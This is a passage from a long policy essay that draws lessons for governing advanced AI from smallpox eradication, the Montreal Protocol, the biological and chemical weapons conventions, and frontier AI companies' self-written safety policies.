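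Synthetic biology may also make it possible to rebuild the virus. Think Global Health argues that in a new outbreak much would depend on how quickly vaccines and treatments reached the site. The world still has to manage a small remaining risk, but routine vaccination has ended and smallpox no longer kills two million people a year.

### Smallpox as a model for AI

People who worry about AI can take some encouragement from this history, because so many experts had dismissed the campaign. But experts were just as wrong when they expected the malaria campaign to succeed, so their confidence at the outset is a poor guide. An article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution draws nine lessons from smallpox that it says apply to most global problems. *Lessons and Benefits* is more cautious, warning that the programme "cannot serve as a template" even for campaigns against other diseases.

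RAND, a research organisation, thinks the right precedent depends on what AI turns out to be like. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, RAND thinks arrangements like those for nuclear technology may suit it. Nuclear technology is a more natural comparison than smallpox, mainly because of money. Governments that were slow to act against smallpox usually lacked resources or were held back by inertia, and WHO could help by paying for a few vehicles or visiting the president. A company or state that expects to grow rich or powerful from advanced AI has a positive reason to refuse to cooperate, and that kind of help will not change its mind.

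An even bigger difference is that dangerous AI can be reinvented. Every case of smallpox came from an earlier one, so the disease ended when the last patient infected nobody. A stolen AI model also has to be copied from an existing one, but a developer with enough chips and skill can train a dangerous system without access to any earlier system. Shutting down every such project would therefore not prevent a new one from starting. WHO's members could stop vaccinating in 1980, but inspectors enforcing a halt to AI development would have to keep working until something else made a new project harmless or impossible.

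The smallpox campaign could also survive its mistakes. When the virus returned to Bangladesh, people died, but the teams went back and broke the new chains of transmission. If Yudkowsky is right that the first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI could be the last, a campaign against that danger would not get a second attempt. It would also have no obvious measure of progress. Smallpox workers could watch the number of cases fall, but the number of AI catastrophes could stay at zero until a fatal one, even if the safeguards were bad.

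AI also has no equivalent of the smallpox vaccine. Vaccination made a country safer even if its neighbours did nothing, so every government had a selfish reason to begin. Making its own system safe does not protect a developer from a careless rival's system.

The campaign's methods for establishing trust apply to AI better than its strategy does. WHO deliberately put sceptics on its certification commissions. In 1974, Indonesia let one of the first commissions go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most other countries followed its example. A government or company that wanted outsiders to believe it had stopped a dangerous AI project could offer the same access, though it would have far more secrets to protect than a health ministry did.

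## The Montreal Protocol and the ozone layer

By the early 1970s a large industry made and sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and expand plastic foam. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all of that trade. Because almost nobody profited from smallpox, the protocol shows better than the smallpox campaign what can happen when governments ask companies to give up something valuable.

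### From a theory to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the first warning that CFCs could destroy ozone in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

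Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978 and a few other countries did the same, but the main European producers resisted, and for a while the science seemed to support their position. The US National Research Council's estimate of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemicals.

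Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The negotiators who met in Montreal in 1987 acted on a well-supported theory and an alarming observation that they still could not explain. The aircraft measurements that firmly tied the hole to chlorine came out shortly after they had finished.

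Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to cut the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by the end of the century and to freeze halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and created a fund for poorer countries. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the rich countries' deadline forward to 1996. By 2009 every member state of the United Nations had ratified the Protocol.

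### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The ozone layer will take much longer to recover because CFCs already in the air survive for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) measures recovery against 1980, before the hole appeared. If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, November 2026), which reports on work by the US agencies NOAA and NASA, gives a slightly later date for the Antarctic hole, the 2070s.

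The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of cold winds that traps air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1–2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their peak level from around 2000. It reached 10.5 million square miles, so the treaty has so far reduced the hole by roughly a tenth to a fifth of its 2026 size. The level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere is a steadier measure, and it has fallen about a third of the way from its peak to where it was before the hole formed.

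### Targets that could tighten

The cuts agreed in 1987 would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up in the stratosphere. But the Protocol gave its members a way to correct this. Panels of scientists report on the state of the atmosphere at least every four years, and a separate panel, which includes many engineers from industry, reports on which uses of a chemical have workable replacements.

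The parties can adjust the schedule for any chemical already on the list. They try to agree by consensus, but if they fail, a qualified majority can decide. The new schedule binds even the countries that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The same expert advice let the parties be flexible about hard cases. They allowed CFC asthma inhalers for years after the general ban, and aircraft still carry halon 1301 for fighting fires because no effective alternative exists, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). A ban without exemptions would have given airlines a reason to oppose the treaty.

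### Trade restrictions and Barrett's argument

Countries can free-ride on efforts to protect the ozone layer. A country that keeps using CFCs still benefits from the protection that other countries pay for, and it may even gain factories as production moves out of the Protocol's member countries. To prevent this, the Protocol banned its members from trading CFCs with non-members. The ban later extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

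Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions changed countries' incentives. Without them, each country does best to stay out whatever the others do. The restrictions deprive outsiders of another trading partner each time a country joins, so once enough countries have joined, the rest do better by joining too. Barrett calls such a treaty self-enforcing because its members want to stay in even without a world government to compel them.

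As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that phasing out CFCs costs a country 3 and that exclusion from trade costs it 6 times the share of other countries in the treaty. The country gets almost the same ozone layer whether or not it joins, so it compares only these two costs. Joining costs less once more than half of the other countries have joined.

| Share of other countries inside | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Cheaper choice |
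|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 1.2 | Stay out |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 80% | 3 | 4.8 | Join |

A country benefits from joining once more than half of all countries have joined, so the rest then join too. Below half, members gradually leave. This resembles Carlsmith's stag hunt, except that the incentive comes from the treaty rather than from fear of the danger, so it works even on a government that does not care about ozone.

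The difficulty is getting past one half. The Protocol helped by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so no country had to bear the costs as part of a small group. The United States also had a strong reason to go first. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that compliance would cost the country about $21 billion, and that the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would exceed a trillion dollars even if it acted alone.

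Countries must also believe that members will carry out the threat. Threats of trade sanctions are often not credible because sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett argues that the protocol's trade restrictions also kept CFC production from moving abroad, so members had their own reason to apply them.

South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods and cars, joined in 1992 and is a common example of the trade restrictions at work. Still, the evidence that the restrictions led countries to join is ambiguous. Members rarely had to impose them on outsiders, which is what we would expect if the threat worked, but also if countries joined for other reasons. Payments to poorer countries and cheaper substitutes arrived in the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the restrictions.

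### Paying poorer countries

China and India used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to need many more refrigerators. They refused to join a treaty that made them pay to repair damage done mostly by rich countries. In response, the treaty's members met in London and created the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. Poorer countries also got about ten more years to phase out CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

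In the illustration, a payment of 2 would reduce a country's cost of joining from 3 to 1. Joining would then be worthwhile once one-sixth of the others had joined, so the threat of exclusion would become effective much earlier.

Money also helped bring members that broke the rules into compliance. Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which had stopped production by the end of 2000.

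Rich countries are now contributing less. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the previous three-year total as a record $965 million. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat calls the new sum adequate. Many delegates disagreed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). If the technical panel is right, some countries will miss their targets or pay more of the cost themselves.

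### Why the industry changed sides

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, fought regulation for years. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work when political pressure eased. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, after a NASA-led panel found ozone declining well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

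The dates suggest that existing substitutes explain at most part of the treaty's success, although they are the popular explanation. Chemists knew which molecules to try, but the substitutes cost more than CFCs, and no company would build factories for them while customers could still buy CFCs. The legal limits made the investment worthwhile. Under those limits, companies also found that much of their CFC use was unnecessary. Electronics companies, which had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent, found that they could often use water or skip cleaning.

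The change posed little threat to the companies. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and firms that knew how to make CFCs were well placed to make the replacements. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas kept their food cold.

The first replacements, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), did less damage to ozone than the chemicals before them but still destroyed some, so the parties soon had to phase them out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which came next, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties agreed to cut HFC consumption by about 80% by 2047. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

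### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

CFC-11 was once the standard gas for making insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2010, so its concentration in the air should have fallen steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that after 2012 the fall had slowed by about half. Emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade, an increase of roughly a quarter.

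Someone was probably making CFC-11 again, since leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain such a sudden rise. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which suggested a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 also rose and fell with other industrial gases typical of air from eastern Asia.

Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, then contacted foam companies in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11, chiefly because it was cheap and worked well. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues used weather models and measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to trace polluted air back to its source. Eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for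 at least 40–60% of the global increase in emissions.

The Chinese government disputed the scale of the violation but inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. By 2019 global emissions of the gas had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level. The violation lasted several years, and some of the gas went into foam that will leak for decades. This delayed the ozone layer's recovery but did not prevent it.

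Verification succeeded in this case, but it depended on the fact that CFC-11 happens to be detectable from far away. The gas escapes, spreads around the world and lasts about fifty years, so scientists could detect the cheating from abroad without China's permission. They were also lucky that stations in South Korea and Japan were downwind. Nobody located the rest of the increase in emissions with any confidence, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring station.

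That gap remains. In Kigali the parties discussed new stations, especially in the global South, but adopted no decision. Possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data. The parties also could not agree on stronger measures against illegal trade. The existing network is deteriorating too. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

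Another discrepancy, still unresolved, involves HFC-23, an extremely potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making another refrigerant. Measurements show more of it in the air than countries report emitting. The parties responded in November 2026 by encouraging governments to share measurements voluntarily and asking scientists for more analysis.

A legal exemption may be doing more harm than the illegal CFC-11 did. The Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials for other products, known as feedstocks, so the 99.5% figure excludes them. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the material would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the study found that feedstock use grew by 163%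 between 2000 and 2024, that about 3.6% escapes, and that these emissions will delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. A planner in 2000 who expected constant use and 0.5% leakage would have underestimated today's emissions by a factor of about 19. The parties postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025.

### Which mechanisms could work for AI

Adjustable targets are the easiest part of the Montreal Protocol to copy. An AI agreement could list dangerous capabilities, or limit the compute used for training, and let its members tighten these targets on expert advice without a new round of ratification. It would need expert reports far more often than the Protocol's every four years. The experts would also have a harder job, because the danger from a given amount of compute changes as methods improve, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases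 it.

Limits on the supply of advanced chips and on access to markets are plausible counterparts to the protocol's trade restrictions. Members of an AI agreement could bar outside developers from selling to their citizens, and this threat would grow with each large economy that joined, much as Barrett describes. It would work best on companies that depend on foreign customers and would not work on a military project, which has no customers.

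The size of the stakes is a more serious problem. In the illustration, a country loses at most 6 from exclusion, even when every other country has joined. If it would lose 10 by giving up the most advanced AI, it is always better off staying out, and the turning point disappears. The trade threat against CFCs could be fairly mild because giving them up was a small sacrifice. For AI, either the threat would have to be much larger or governments would have to believe that joining protects them from a catastrophe they would otherwise suffer.

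Payments could persuade countries to stay out of the race if they want the benefits of AI but have little desire to build the most powerful systems themselves. The payments might take the form of medical tools, cheap access to approved models or a share of the profits. It is hard to imagine a fund large enough to buy off the leading developers, because advanced AI is most of their business rather than 2% of it.

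Air monitoring has only a weak equivalent in AI. Outsiders can detect a large data centre by its power use and heat, but they cannot tell from these whether it is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Detection would also have to come sooner, because a single hidden AI project might be enough to cause the catastrophe, whereas the ozone layer could absorb several years of illegal CFC-11 emissions.

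No known substitute for advanced AI is both harmless and equally profitable. Narrow systems that read medical scans or predict the shapes of proteins are valuable, but customers pay for general AI because it can do many kinds of human work, and that same ability makes it dangerous. A reliable method for making equally capable AI safe would count as a substitute, and an agreement to require it would then be fairly easy to reach. DuPont's conduct gives some reason to think binding limits would push companies to spend more on finding a substitute. But DuPont's chemists already knew which molecules to try and could test them in a laboratory, whereas nobody yet knows how to confirm that an AI system more capable than its makers is safe.

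## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Scientists caught the makers of illegal CFC-11 because the gas drifted abroad. A secret weapons programme seldom leaves such a clear trace, so other countries must rely on inspectors, defectors or luck. Comparing two treaties on similar weapons gives a rough idea of how much inspectors add. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans poison gas and similar weapons and has a permanent inspectorate.

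### Why the biological ban has no inspectors

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in the late 1960s. According to Asia Times' *Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021), the original proposal required countries to identify facilities that could make such weapons and let an international agency inspect them. The Soviet Union objected to banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. According to ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the stockpile destroyed, whether or not other countries agreed to a treaty. In 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on the condition that it leave out the verification provisions, and Britain and the United States conceded.

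The concession seemed small because a rival who cheated would apparently gain little. Historians still argue about Nixon's reasons, but the weapons' limited military value was probably one of them. The treaty lets a member complain to the UN Security Council about a suspected violation, but the Soviet Union had a veto there and could block any investigation of itself.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business. By some estimates, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that a single plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year. The programme also developed smallpox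 as a weapon while the Soviet government was donating vaccine to help eradicate the disease.

Outsiders' best early clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons plant, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised it on these weapons, found the meat story plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in the 1980s.

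Meselson could not investigate on site until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible. His team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the release. Farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced.

Knowledge of the wider programme came mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. By then the violation had lasted for most of the time the treaty had been in force. The BWC could not prevent it because it had no enforcement mechanism, as Tucker argues in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*.

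The lack of inspectors also hurt honest members, who could not prove they were honest. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. In a stag hunt like Carlsmith's, such a belief is enough to keep both sides racing.

The treaty still did some good. Richard Guthrie, who reports on its meetings as CBW Events, says in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that it played a major part in preventing biological weapons from becoming widespread. That is plausible, though many countries may not have wanted them anyway. But the ban failed on coverage, because it bound almost every country except the one with the largest programme.

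### The inspection protocol that collapsed

Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, called the treaty's original verification provisions "very limited". Members tried to replace them: government experts studied possible methods in 1992–93, and from 1995 negotiators drafted a legally binding protocol. By 2001 the draft provided for declarations of relevant facilities, visits to some of them, investigations of suspected violations and a new organisation to run the system. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats, and the talks stopped. According to the Arms Control Association, diplomats avoided the word "verification" in the treaty's documents for years afterwards, in deference to the United States.

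The American objection had some merit. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb, and the treaty allows members to study dangerous germs for defence. Suppose that one facility in a thousand is making weapons, and that inspectors recognise a guilty facility 80% of the time but wrongly suspect 5% of innocent ones. They would suspect about 60 innocent facilities for every guilty one they caught. If they cleared a guilty facility, its owners could use the clean report as cover.

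Inspectors can follow up a suspicion before reaching a conclusion, though, by returning, taking samples and comparing records. There is also some evidence that visits work against a large programme. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts concealed what they could and explained away the rest, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive. Because they had Pasechnik's information to guide them, the visits are much better evidence that inspectors can test a tip than that they can find an unknown programme.

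Verification techniques have improved since then. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, points to openly available data and to microbial forensics, which traces a germ to its origin. He adds that a gap remains between what is technically possible and the views of the treaty's members. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the BWC will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the CWC, but they don't expect them soon. Revill (2024), in *Possible Models of BWC Verification*, argues that designs other than a full copy of the CWC might cost less and still raise confidence.

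### Four staff and a deadline

The BWC's only permanent office, its Implementation Support Unit, has three full-time staff and a fourth whose post runs from 2023 to 2027. By comparison, the CWC's organisation employs about 500 people. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed expanding the unit to seven staff. CBW Events (2026) reported that in February 2026 negotiators agreed on the paragraph that expands the unit but left the number of staff blank.

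Members set up that working group in 2022, and it was the first forum in two decades to take up verification again. It hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but at its December session that year it ran out of time on page 21 of a 29-page draft, according to CBW Events (2025). By the end of August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text.

Delegates made progress on verification, among other issues. A small group led by the Netherlands worked out wording on what future talks should cover: banned activities, germs and toxins (and their quantities), equipment, and means of delivery. Delegates were still arguing about whether any resulting measures could be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deeper dispute over exports: some countries want easier access to biological technology, while others insist on their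 right to refuse sales.

The group works by consensus, so one country can block any decision. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections, and the United States has objected to several passages. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026.

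Even complete success there would not produce inspections. The 2025 draft would create another working group, this one to develop verification measures. Unless members called a special conference sooner, the group would report to the review conference due in 2032, 57 years after the treaty took effect. Biology will keep advancing in the meantime. According to the programme published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were due to brief delegates during the August session on how AI is starting to lower the barriers to misusing biology.

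### How the chemical ban works

The CWC begins with declarations. Soon after joining, a state must list its chemical weapons and the factories that have made them since 1946. Every year it also reports on civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three schedules:

- Schedule 1 contains substances such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use.
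- Schedule 2 contains ingredients of weapons that industry uses in modest amounts.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals such as phosgene, which factories use in bulk to make plastics.

The ban extends beyond these lists to any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, then make routine visits to check that the declarations are true. They compare records with equipment and stocks, and may take samples. Before the COVID-19 pandemic they carried out about 240 inspections of industrial sites a year, roughly one for every twenty sites open to inspection. They visit the riskiest plants more often, but if they chose sites at random, a given plant would have about a 40% chance of at least one visit in ten years. Routine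 visits cover only declared sites, so a secret plant would never receive one.

Challenge inspections are meant to deal with secret plants. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment and can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century, perhaps because a failed accusation would embarrass the accuser and invite a challenge in return.

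The destruction of declared chemical weapons has gone better. Inspectors watched as states burned their weapons or broke them down chemically. The United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW then confirmed that eight countries had destroyed everything they had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes. The work took 26 years and missed both the original deadline of 2007 and the extended deadline of 2012. Russia and the United States, which had owned most of the weapons, were late because safe destruction was expensive and technically difficult.

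### What states did not declare

The OPCW could confirm the destruction only of what governments had declared. Syria is the worst case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Security Council ordered the elimination of Syria's chemical weapons in resolution 2118, and by mid-2014 Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

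By then, President Bashar al-Assad's forces were dropping chlorine on towns. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people, and a joint UN-OPCW team held the government responsible. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate that November. OPCW members then gave the organisation the power to name perpetrators, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that the programme might have included more than a hundred sites that his government had not declared.

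Inspection in Syria removed most of a large chemical arsenal during a civil war, and OPCW staff identified gaps in the government's declaration years before the regime fell. But Assad faced no penalty severe enough to change his behaviour, and the veto held by his ally Russia made one unlikely.

Russia is another suspected violator. It announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in England. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026), Britain imposed sanctions in July 2026 on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and over a chemical believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Russia denies responsibility.

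### How much inspection explains

The two bans are fairly strong evidence that inspection helps governments carry out a disarmament they have already accepted. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of the declared chemical stockpiles, while nobody could say what the Soviet Union had done with its biological ones. The bans are weaker evidence that inspection stops a determined cheat, since Syria cheated with inspectors in the country.

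It would also be a mistake to credit inspection with the whole difference, because the two treaties differed in several other ways:

- *Military usefulness.* By the 1990s the United States and Russia had little need for ageing chemical stockpiles that were dangerous to store. Soviet planners in the 1970s, unlike American ones, still saw a use for biological weapons.
- *Ease of hiding.* A chemical arsenal for a large war weighs thousands of tonnes and needs depots and special factories. A biological programme can keep its germs in a freezer and grow them when it needs them.
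- *Industry's interest.* Chemical companies helped to design the CWC's inspections, and governments held many trial inspections in the 1980s to find out what worked. Drug companies feared for their secrets and were much more hostile to the BWC protocol.

The politics had also changed, since states negotiated the BWC in the middle of the Cold War and finished the CWC just after it, when Moscow had already accepted inspectors under other arms treaties. Governments that mean to comply find it easier to admit inspectors, so some of the CWC's success may come from its members' intentions. The Soviet Union's insistence on removing verification in 1971 may have been an early sign that it planned to violate the BWC.

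Finally, the known violations are a poor measure of the total. A chemical attack produces victims within minutes, but a secret germ laboratory that never has an accident may leave no evidence, so the BWC's record could be worse than it looks.

### Which treaty AI resembles

The largest AI projects are at least as hard to hide as a chemical arsenal, because their data centres use so much power. Governments could declare these sites, much as they once declared nerve-gas depots, and let inspectors count the chips.

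Inside the data centre, the problem looks more like the one with biological weapons, because chips, like fermenters, have both harmless and dangerous uses. Intentions are equally hard to judge. A laboratory may bring out a dangerous ability in a model to study defences against it, and BWC members have never agreed on a way to tell defensive research from offensive research. A trained model is also easy to copy and fits on a few storage drives, so a government could surrender its data centre and keep the model, just as it could destroy a germ factory and keep a vial.

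AI would be easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because computers can record their work in far more detail than fermenters can. Proposals for a verified halt to superintelligence try to use this capability. But AI developers guard their methods at least as closely as drug companies do, and would probably raise the same objections to inspections.

On balance, the chemical weapons ban is the better comparison as long as dangerous AI needs a very large data centre. It fits less well as better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, because small projects could then hide among thousands of ordinary computing sites. Governments that want inspections therefore have a reason to agree on them while the sites are still easy to find.

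## The spread of safety policies among frontier AI developers

The nearest thing AI has so far to an inspectorate like the OPCW is a set of rules that AI companies have written for themselves. Since autumn 2026, two of them have also agreed to let a few outsiders in to check. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its frontier safety policy is a published commitment that specifies the safeguards required at each dangerous level of capability. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and about a dozen companies had one by the end of 2025. For most of that time no law required these policies, so their adoption is a good test of how far safety practices can spread by example.

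### How a race to the top works

Competition between AI companies tends to discourage caution, because a company that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals three months to catch up. Anthropic's founders believed that competition could also encourage safety through a "race to the top", in which one developer's good safety practice spreads to others because staff, customers, the press and regulators reward it.

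*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how recruitment can help spread responsible practices between companies. When a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of a practice it has adopted, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the other companies the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

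Amodei runs Anthropic, whose strategy this theory justifies, and he does not name the practices or the rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the mechanism but sees a flaw in it. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise its safety practices to get hired. This could mislead the other companies about what candidates care about.

Even if Amodei is right about recruitment, the mechanism should favour some practices over others. Candidates can reward only the practices they can see, and a rival will copy only those that would hurt it less than losing staff. Publishing a policy easily meets both conditions. Halting a training run for six months is also visible, but a company that did so could lose its place among the leaders.

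The recruiting advantage of a practice also shrinks as it spreads, whereas under the Montreal Protocol each country that joined increased the trade losses of those still outside. Once every company follows a practice, it gives candidates no reason to prefer one company over another. A company that dropped it alone might still lose staff, but if several dropped it together, candidates would have nowhere better to go.

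### From one policy to a dozen

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set security measures and limits on release for each level. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated the risk from models from "low" to "critical" in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI said it would not release a model still rated above "medium" after safeguards, or continue developing one still rated "critical". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

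Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the risks below thresholds it would set itself. Meta, Amazon and several others published frameworks around the deadline, while some signatories missed it.

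The order of events fits the race to the top, since Anthropic went first and its closest rivals followed within eight months. But governments were also pressing companies to adopt such policies. Britain had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments included a deadline. Anthropic's example probably influenced the content of the policies more than companies' decisions to write them.

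Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, defended the haste in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He expected proper research on AI risk to take decades to mature, so he wanted companies to publish vague, lightly justified commitments early and improve them with use, as they do with early versions of their products. He suggested that critics worry less about rigour than about how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. His argument is reasonable as long as the revisions respond to better knowledge of the risks.

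### What spread and what did not

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, shows that developers' policies have become similar. The policies typically list dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They also specify when the company will test for those capabilities, how it will protect the model from theft, and what safeguards it will add before release. Many also describe conditions under which the company would halt deployment or development.

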